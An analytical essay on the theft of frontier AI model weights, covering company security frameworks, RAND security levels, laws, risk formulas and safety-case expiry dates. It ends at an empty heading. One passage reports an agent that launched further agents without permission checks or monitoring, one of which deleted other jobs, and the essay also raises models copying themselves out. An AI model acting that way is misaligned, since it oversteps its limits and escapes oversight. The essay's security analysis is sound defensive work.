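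The safety argument for Anthropic's newer models depends more on security. Fable 5, which the public can use, and Mythos 5, which is available by invitation, have identical weights but different classifiers, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. In February, Anthropic had judged that its best model could not give well-resourced attackers substantial help. In the system card for the two newer models, Anthropic (2026) judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such attackers. The company still placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel weapons, but found this harder to decide than for earlier models.

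The theft argument does not cover cyberattacks that a thief could carry out with Mythos 5. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic's policy does not include cyberattacks among its four categories of risk, so no chapter rates that danger. This is an odd omission, since the company held the model back from general release because of its hacking ability.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause does less to prevent theft, because thieves can also take unreleased models. By August Anthropic already had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

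### What Anthropic recommends for more dangerous models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in early December, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ widely on security.

| Capability threshold | Who should get no significant help from stolen weights | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
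|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Replacing scarce experts in making novel weapons of these kinds | Threat actors generally, including well-resourced teams | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
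| Automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields, including AI | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research projects; logs of all critical development work, analysed by AI |

Anthropic recommends security measures for the second and third thresholds but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that this is a collective action problem, because if one careful developer stopped to build better defences while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Instead, the company has made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

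A safety case is supposed to show that a system is safe enough. The claim that stopping would make the world worse may be right as a matter of strategy, but it is a reason to go ahead without having shown that. Readers of a future Risk Report should check which of these two kinds of argument supports the decision.

SL4 also looks too low for the stated goal of the recommendation on automated research, unless the leading countries all enforce the same safety rules. Even teams backed by top-tier states are supposed to gain no significant help from stolen weights, but SL4 does not cover such states' top-priority operations, and a model that can automate AI research would surely be a top priority. Anthropic narrows the gap by excluding attackers who are themselves subject to a credible safety regime, so shared rules would leave developers with fewer states to defend against.

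Insiders come back into scope at this threshold. The policy says that even a malicious employee with maximum access should not be able to cause a catastrophe, and it extends the necessary controls to the chief executive. Anthropic therefore thinks a developer must eventually deal with insiders, though it leaves them out today.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets out "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. It recommends a level of security for each: about SL2 for a model that gives people with low or medium resources serious help with biological or chemical weapons, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it.

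Google DeepMind recommends the weakest security of the three for a model useful for biological weapons. It explained in an earlier version that people with modest resources are unlikely to pose much of a threat to the weights. Anthropic reasons the same way about variant 5, and the reasoning has the same weakness in both cases, because a more capable thief could steal the model and leak it. Models that can do AI research get more protection because a thief could use them to build still more powerful ones. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, and it warns that one company's precautions achieve little if others do not take them.

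OpenAI uses its own security standard rather than RAND's levels. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires security controls that meet its "High" standard once a model reaches High capability, for example in biology. The framework describes that standard through practices such as modelling threats, layering defences, restricting access and commissioning independent audits. These practices are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell from the list which attackers OpenAI expects to stop, so they cannot easily compare the standard with SL3 or SL4.

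The same version called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Astra has since reached that level in cybersecurity. The risk from theft depends on whether OpenAI's security improved as much as its control over customers.

All three companies, then, connect more dangerous abilities to stronger security. None of them requires its safety case to hold after a theft.

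### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or insiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply with this provision by publishing a modest plan and following it.

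The law's reporting rule is also narrow. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief quietly keeps a copy, the developer may therefore not have to report the theft under that part of the definition. Outsiders would then have no way of knowing that an assumption in the company's safety case had failed.

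The European Union goes further in its AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed it. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside non-state attackers. They must also protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them, and report a serious breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it.

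The final Code omits the reference to RAND's SL3 that had appeared in drafts, so each company can still choose how ambitious its security goal is. But the Code's requirement to cover insiders is hard to reconcile with the scope of Anthropic's ASL-3. A company could argue that it meets the requirement by covering insiders who lack access to the weights, though these are the insiders least able to steal them.

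The Code also waives its security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This matches part of OpenAI's reasoning for releasing gpt-oss. For frontier models, which do not qualify for the waiver, European rules take the same approach as the developers. They require a company to specify potential attackers and defend against them, but not to assess what would happen if the defence failed.

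### The likeliest thieves are the ones left out

The main criticism of this approach is that it excludes the attackers most likely to succeed. Leading states have the skill to steal a frontier model's weights and good reasons to want them. Employees with access already have much of what they need. If most of the danger comes from these two groups, showing that criminals and activists would fail does little to show that the model is safe.

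The probability of theft splits roughly into two parts:

q ≈ q(attackers in scope) + q(attackers out of scope)

Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten successful thefts would come from attackers outside the scope. A developer that was completely secure against all other attackers would then reduce q by only a tenth. Its security programme could be excellent by the standards of ordinary companies and still do little to strengthen the safety case.

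Defenders can reply that states have little interest in the particular harms that these safety cases cover. This reply is somewhat persuasive for homemade biological weapons, depending on whether the likely thieves are also likely to misuse the model. It doesn't help with automated AI research, because there Anthropic is worried about the state's own use of the model. It also does little to address insiders, since an employee who posts the weights online completes the first two steps of variant 6 in a few hours.

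Another reply is that no company can currently keep out the best state attackers, so it would be unfair to hold one developer to that standard. This is a fair point about blame and about whether customers would be safer with a competitor, but it doesn't affect how much damage a stolen model could do. In February Anthropic said that its rating of "very low but not negligible" covered both the risk it adds and the total risk if every developer behaved as it does. The fact that other developers are no more secure can't support the claim about total risk.

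The nuclear comparison is weaker here too. Nuclear plant operators can rely on their country's armed forces to defend them against enemy states, but it is much less clear who would defend AI developers. If a government took responsibility for this defence, a company could reasonably leave the most capable attackers out of its safety case and cite the government's protection instead.

Companies have also begun to give their AI agents the kind of access that makes human insiders dangerous. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents without permission checks or monitoring. The incident was discovered because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no record to confirm it,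 and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. thezvi remains unconvinced that the company can reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

### Whether Anthropic meets its own standard

Naming the attackers lets critics check the claim, as two disputes about Anthropic show.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop insiders with access to systems that process the weights. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic described the change as minor.

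Greenblatt's objection is serious even if the new scope was more realistic. A developer that can redefine its list of attackers shortly before a launch can make almost any level of security sufficient. thezvi makes the broader complaint that frontier companies can be expected to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. On this view, a company should need an especially strong reason to relax a rule when a pending release depends on the change.

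Later in 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably failing to meet even the revised standard. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by other companies, such as Amazon and Google, so the weights can be no safer than those data centres. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and a large cloud provider could assemble a very good team with physical access to the machines. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team if the provider's leaders wanted the weights.

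Jason Clinton, a senior member of Anthropic's security staff, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Clinton added that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

The reply answers a charge that Anthropic had relaxed its rules for cloud providers. Habryka instead claimed that the rules, even if Anthropic applied them everywhere, would not stop a provider from taking weights held in its own buildings. This amounts to a breach only if a provider's staff count as corporate spies, who are in scope, rather than as insiders with persistent access, who are not. Anthropic's published definitions do not settle which category applies. Anthropic later said that suppliers' security varies in quality, which lends some support to Habryka's premise but is not evidence that a provider has ever tried to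 take the weights.

Anthropic has since made such disputes harder to resolve. Earlier versions of its policy listed specific controls for each level, but the company dropped the lists in 2026 because it found them too rigid. The current policy calls for a strong argument instead. This gives Anthropic's security staff room to adapt, but critics can no longer check a list for missing controls.

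## The view that theft should be weighed by its probability and timing

A developer can treat theft as a risk that builds up for as long as the weights exist. This is a middle option between requiring every safety case to survive theft and leaving the most capable thieves out of it. The developer would estimate how likely theft is and how much harm would follow, add the result to the total risk, and give the safety case an expiry date.

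### The time before an ability spreads

Timing matters because AI abilities that start out rare tend to become common. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies with "frontier targets", which concern the best models of the day, from those with "fixed-capability targets", which concern one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but once one developer has reached a particular level of ability, the cost of matching it falls fast. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

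Toner concludes that trying to stop such an ability from ever spreading would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. But society gets some warning, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when the ability becomes widely available. During that time, governments and companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help infrastructure operators rework their cybersecurity. They can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying their spread.

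A theft ends the buffer early for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief publishes the weights. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short even without a theft, especially if AI advances very quickly, and that the argument does not cover AI systems that seize control themselves. The argument is therefore of little use for the part of a safety case about a model escaping on its own.

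*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and their co-authors, describes what society could do with the time. It traces harm through five stages: development of an ability, its diffusion to users, a harmful use, the initial harm, and the wider impact. Adaptation means reducing the expected damage without changing which abilities exist or how far they have spread. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, international agreements that make it easier to catch and prosecute them count as "avoidance", because they discourage the harmful use. Tools that find and patch software flaws are "defence" against the initial harm, and backup power for hospitals is a "remedy" that limits the wider impact.

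Weight security works at the diffusion stage. Adaptation can still reduce harm after security fails, but it can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use its lead over other developers as a buffer. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how the company gave selected technology partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could strengthen their defences before less responsible developers had similar models. Anyone who stole the weights in those months could have started attacking while that work was still under way.

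### The risk formula

In shorter notation, the earlier formula for treating theft as one possible outcome is

R = (1 − p)g + pu

Here R is the total risk over a year, p (previously q) is the chance that somebody has stolen the weights, g is the risk while the developer's safeguards are in place, and u is the risk once someone has a copy without those safeguards. R, g and u should count only the danger the model adds to what people could do anyway.

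The risk model by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues can supply rough figures for g and u, since it estimates risk with and without safeguards. But it covers only novices, so its figure for u could be far too low for a skilled thief.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5%, g is 0.1% and u is 2%. Then R is 0.195%, and theft accounts for about half of it.

| Change | p | g | u | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
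| None | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.195% |
| Safeguards ten times better | 5% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.11% |
| Capability limit | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| Chance of theft halved | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.15% |
| All three | 2.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Making the safeguards ten times better cuts the total risk by less than half, and perfect safeguards would still leave a risk of 0.1%. A developer in this position would do better to work next on security or on limiting what the model can do. The example slightly understates the benefit of limiting capability, because a model that knows less is also less dangerous when someone gets past its safeguards, so g would probably fall too.

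Unlike the strict view, the formula gives credit for security. It also requires the developer to quantify the risk of theft by every attacker that a security-based case would exclude.

### Different thieves

Using a single p and a single u ignores large differences between attackers. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, restating RAND's categories, gives a standard operation by leading state hackers a budget of up to $10 million and a team of about 100. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states may have up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews place both companies at or just below SL3, so state hackers have a much better chance of success than criminal groups.

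With several kinds of attacker, the formula becomes

R = (1 − Σpᵢ)g + Σpᵢuᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance that attacker i steals the weights and uᵢ is the risk if that happens. This treats the thefts as mutually exclusive, which is close enough when each is unlikely. The overall p of 5% might break down like this, again with made-up numbers for the risk of homemade biological weapons:

| Thief | pᵢ | uᵢ | Contribution to R |
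|---|---|---|---|
| State that keeps the model to itself | 4% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Criminals who sell copies | 0.6% | 5% | 0.03% |
| Employee who posts the weights online | 0.4% | 12.5% | 0.05% |

The contributions still add up to 0.1%, and the average u, weighted by how likely each theft is, is still 2%. But anyone who sees only the averages will misjudge which measures would lower R most. Halving the chance of theft by the state takes two percentage points off p. By the simple formula, R should then fall to 0.157%, but it falls only to 0.187%. Halving the chance that an employee leaks the weights takes just 0.2 points off p, but lowers R to 0.170%. An unweighted average would be worse still, because it gives the wrong total even at the start.

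The table would be different for another kind of harm. If the danger is that a state uses the model to automate its own AI research, the first row could easily outweigh the other two. A developer therefore needs a separate calculation for each type of harm. Each u should include the chance that the thief passes the weights to others.

### Putting a date on the case

Even a modest yearly risk of theft accumulates over time. If the chance of theft is h each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. Over five years, this is about 23% if h is 5% and about 67% if h is 20%.

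Thieves keep the weights they steal, so p in the formula should be the chance that a theft has happened by the year in question, not just the chance of a theft during that year. The table continues the example, with g still at 0.1%.

| Year | Theft by then, at 5% a year | Theft by then, at 20% a year | R at 5% a year, u stays at 2% | R at 5% a year, u halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
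| 2 | 10% | 36% | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 19% | 59% | 0.45% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 0.53% | 0.11% |

Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 0.3% a year. If u stays at 2%, the safety case holds for two years and fails in the third, so it should expire after the second year. If the theft risk were 20% a year, the case would fail immediately. If u halves every year, the case never fails, because the harm a thief could do shrinks faster than the chance of theft grows.

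u might fall for two reasons. Society may adapt, for example by repairing the software that the model could attack. Or similar models may become freely available, so that the stolen copy adds less to what people can already do. The time this takes, called the diffusion lag, has to be measured. In that case theft matters less to the developer's safety case, but the world is no safer. But u may not fall. Toner mentions the possibility that new techniques will suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

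The yearly chance of theft should drop as a model ages and better ones appear, since few thieves will bother with an obsolete model. A real calculation would therefore need a separate estimate for each year.

Safety cases with time limits have been proposed before. Under the framework by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, a developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%, during a stated "deployment window". To extend the window, the developer needs a new assessment, much as operators in other industries must renew their certificates. Auditors also check the case continuously and revoke approval if new evidence undermines it.

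Current practice comes close to this. Anthropic has committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to repeat their risk assessment at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that they must carry out the assessment before major deployment decisions, such as a significant update.

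These are review dates, though, when the developer has to look at the evidence again. An expiry date would be stricter, because the developer would also lose its justification for carrying on unless it could make a new case.

Closing the public service does not protect the weights, so the expiry date should cover storage as well. By that date, the developer should delete the weights, move them somewhere much harder to reach, or show that a theft would no longer do much harm. The date is also a deadline for others the safety case relies on. If it assumes that hospitals will have repaired their systems within two years, somebody has to check that the repairs are being made.

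### When the numbers are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows p or u. Developers have very few confirmed thefts of weights to count, and nobody can run an experiment to measure how much damage a stolen frontier model would do.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. GovAI combined their answers with a risk model and estimated that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra harm a year. This is roughly the u for a model that anyone can download, but it is of little use for estimating the harm from a model that a state keeps to itself.

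Even a well-structured case leaves a lot of doubt. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but a reader had to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such levels when the components include judgements about the future. They found that attempting the calculation still improved the safety case, because it showed which doubts mattered most.

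They also suggest making estimates more repeatable by having language models simulate a panel of experts. That might help a reviewer check how a developer arrived at its figure for p. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and language models have no special information about an intelligence agency's plans.

A harder problem is that thieves, unlike storms, can react to the estimate and may study the defences. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with an attacker who must choose between two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut them to 200,000.

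Based on the defender's figures, the attacker will choose B, so all the protection should go there. But suppose that the defender's probabilities are accurate, and that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work and will switch to A if it would not. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox argue that no expert can validly estimate choices that depend on knowledge only the attacker has. Someone planning to steal weights may know of a software flaw or an employee's debt that the developer doesn't know about.

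Multiplying p by u also makes it easy to forget that they are linked. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised a similar formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. The most dangerous AI models are often the ones most worth stealing. If a new model has twice the old one's u and attracts twice as many capable thieves, its theft risk could be four times as high.

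Brown and Cox recommend working with a whole range of probabilities that fit what the defender knows, and choosing the option that does best in the worst case. A safety case can do something similar by turning the formula round. If T is the highest acceptable risk, the case holds as long as

p ≤ (T − g)/(u − g)

With T at 0.3% and g at 0.1%, the limit on p is about 50% if u is 0.5%, 10.5% if u is 2%, and 4% if u is 5%. The developer only needs to show that p is below the limit, which is much easier than estimating p exactly. If p could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the case is sound for the least dangerous model, where u is 0.5%, and unproven for the other two.

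People who reject such rough figures still have to decide whether to deploy the AI model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The strict view avoids estimating p but still needs an estimate of u. The security-based view needs a judgement that the attackers in scope will probably fail, which is a qualitative estimate of p. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues claim only that an uncertain risk model, such as theirs, is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that making every assumption as pessimistic as possible can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

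### Small probabilities as an excuse

A developer who wants to release a model can always make it pass by choosing a small enough p. With the same threshold, a model certain to cause a catastrophe if stolen would pass as long as p was below 0.2%. Outsiders can check little of a company's security, so they would struggle to prove that the developer's estimate of p was too low.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a good reason to distrust very low estimates. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, X, they really give its probability on the assumption that their argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

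P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than reported. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is ordinary. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

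The same correction applies to p, the probability of theft. Suppose a company's security team estimates a 0.1% chance of theft, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the team has overlooked something serious, such as a careless supplier, in which case the chance of theft is 20%. The combined figure is about 2.1%, some twenty times the team's estimate. To lower the estimated risk, the company needs a second argument that does not depend on the security team being right, such as evidence that the model could do little harm even if stolen.

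Regulators could also set a minimum value for p, which a developer could go below only with evidence from outside the company. With a minimum of 1%, no model in the example could pass if its u were above about 20%. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues also suggest that regulators demand lower probabilities for worse harms, and that they review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous. These rules would bring back some of the strict view's caution for the worst outcomes, but they would work only if the company does not choose both its p and the people who check it.

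### Thefts that nobody notices

When a developer learns of a theft, p becomes 1 and R jumps to u. In the example, the risk rises from 0.195% to 2%, and the safety case no longer holds. But a careful thief will try to leave no trace, so the case may have failed long before anyone finds out.

A suspected theft may never be confirmed or ruled out. After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 14 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the "swarm" involved had taken OpenAI weights. That forecast requires both that a theft happened and that someone proves it in time, so the probability of an actual theft could be considerably higher.

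Giving the safety case a calendar expiry date solves part of this problem. The developer sets the date on the assumption that no theft will ever be detected, so the case lapses on time even if a theft goes unnoticed. If a theft is discovered, the case expires sooner.

Good detection could justify a later date. In the earlier example, with a theft risk of 5% a year, the case fails once the chance of a past theft exceeds 10.5%. If the developer would notice half of all thefts, four years without a detected theft reduce that chance from 19% to about 10%, and the case could run for four years instead of two. If it would notice only one theft in ten, the chance is still 13% after three years without a detected theft, and the original date has to stand. A developer that wants to cite the absence of any known theft should therefore first show how often its monitoring catches people trying to copy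 the weights, for instance by hiring a team to try it without warning the staff on duty.

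## How likely theft is, by security level and by the record so far

Every value of p in the examples so far was invented. The evidence for a real value consists of expert judgements about attackers' abilities and a short record of past attacks. Most of the judgements come from RAND's 2024 study, which also defined the five security levels.

### How RAND assessed the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 12 security specialists from government and industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and the published literature, the researchers compiled 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. They included a route if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched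 for real cases that had never become public.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor does not know about |
| Misusing genuine logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A hidden backdoor in a security product |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
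| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software |
| Reaching closed networks and data | 3 | Picking up signals that computers leak |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Suppliers | 3 | Going through a vendor with access to information |
| People | 5 | Bribery, extortion or planting a job applicant |

The experts then scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for five classes of attacker, one for each security level. Eight routes scored 1 for every class up to criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for state hackers. A company that plans only for criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight.

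These scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several obstacles remain. For both reasons, the scores overstate the chance that one operation would steal a frontier model's weights. But each score covers only one operation, and a determined attacker can keep trying. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

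RAND also warned that its assessments could be too low. Capable states probably know methods that the experts do not. These states also reuse their tools, so an intelligence service may spend very little on an attack that would be expensive for a newcomer.

The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but they disagreed much more about states. At the extremes, some thought that the measures RAND lists for SL3 would keep out every attacker, and others thought that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The study is therefore a better guide to the threat from criminals than to the threat from states, on which the argument about theft mostly depends.

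### What each level requires

For each level, RAND drew up a list of minimum measures, which includes everything from the levels below.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, guarded data centres | Not specified |
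| SL3 | Interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, staff integrity tests | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top-secret material | 8 |

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. At SL3 the developer must assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, and so reduce how many people and programs can reach the weights. Some of the experts insisted on a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

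At SL4 the developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. RAND's list includes confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts data in memory and protects it even from the operating system. Most of the experts saw this as an important next step, but in 2024 it was not ready for routine use with AI models.

Extra effort in one area of security does not make up for a gap in another. For example, an excellent firewall does not protect the weights from an employee who takes a bribe.

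In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Some of the work would take years, and the developer would probably need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND study's first author, wrote that the United States would still be years from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if its security depended on doing so tomorrow. The essay proposes a two-to-three-year government programme, starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them and moving on to full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

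### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of choosing it. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, though the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

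The draft adapts ten families of controls from a US government catalogue. They centre on the "weight enclave", a set of machines in a single building that holds the weights and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Research that does not need direct access to the weights takes place on a wider network around the enclaves. Neither the enclaves nor the wider network is connected to the internet.

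The rooms resemble those where governments handle secret intelligence, with shielding against leaked radio signals, no wireless devices and, where safety rules allow, no windows. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Staff who guard the most sensitive material are vetted most thoroughly, and two people must approve any important operation on the weights.

The most useful control for a safety case may be a hardware cap on the rate of outgoing data, because it works even if the other defences fail and nobody notices the intruder. In the earlier example, copying a two-terabyte model took 44 hours. A cap of about half a megabit per second would stretch that to a year. Compression can shorten the copying time, so the developer should set the cap well below the calculated rate.

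Parts of the plan depend on technology that does not exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of that protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' commercial security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Changing a chip's design takes years. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between sites against a hostile state.

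### What SL5 would cost in speed

Researchers' daily work would be harder because they could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Each program would have to pass testing first. They could still experiment quickly on the wider network, but only on work that does not need direct access to the protected weights.

Training could suffer more, because enclaves in different buildings may not connect over a network, and any transfer too large for the data cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They mention a speculative alternative in which staff carry updates between buildings once a day.

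The data cap also limits how much work a company can get out of its own model. If a token takes up four bytes, half a megabit per second is enough for about 16,000 tokens a second. If each AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, roughly 300 agents can send their full output outside the enclave. A company running many thousands would have to process most of their output inside. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out.

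Serving a model to customers would be harder still, since the SL5 network has no public connections. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all at this level. The standard is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own AI research, where the model's most valuable work is internal. SL5 does not yet offer a practical way to lower p for a model that the public uses every day.

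Thiergart also doubted that companies could simply copy government practice. Security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would want to move to a remote data centre. Thiergart thought that dividing information as strictly as US secrecy programmes do would reduce productivity too much to be practical.

A cheaper option is to protect the most dangerous models first. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, proposes that companies list all the models they use internally and defend the riskiest ones against state hackers. These would include versions whose refusals the company has removed for testing, since a thief would not have to remove them. The proposal would slow fewer people down, but the public model's weights would be no better protected than they are now.

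### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the companies' warnings about AI and their spending on security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

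Anthropic disputed how the story described the reviews and said that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to an exact rating, since outside reviewers could miss good controls that the company keeps secret, though they could just as easily miss weaknesses. The objection is weaker against the claim about states, because Anthropic itself leaves the most capable state attackers out of scope.

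Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 and says they have adopted a few SL4 measures, such as Anthropic's rule that only approved software may run. In May 2025, Thiergart informally placed most of them between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with some much further behind. If both estimates are about right, the leading companies gained at most one level in a year and a half, while their models became much more valuable to steal.

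Even a small shortfall from SL3 matters, because safety cases that rely on security usually assume that criminals would fail to steal the weights. A company just below SL3 cannot make that assumption about criminal syndicates or insiders.

Both companies' security is at least one full level below what is needed to defend against a leading state. Whether such a state steals the weights therefore depends less on the companies' defences than on whether it seriously tries. RAND defines SL4 attackers as institutions that can run operations of that standard more than 100 times a year, so a state could try without giving up much else.

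Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. Mehta reports that these steps could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wanted the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies, which would help them defend against the eight attack routes that only states can use.

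### The record of attempts and thefts

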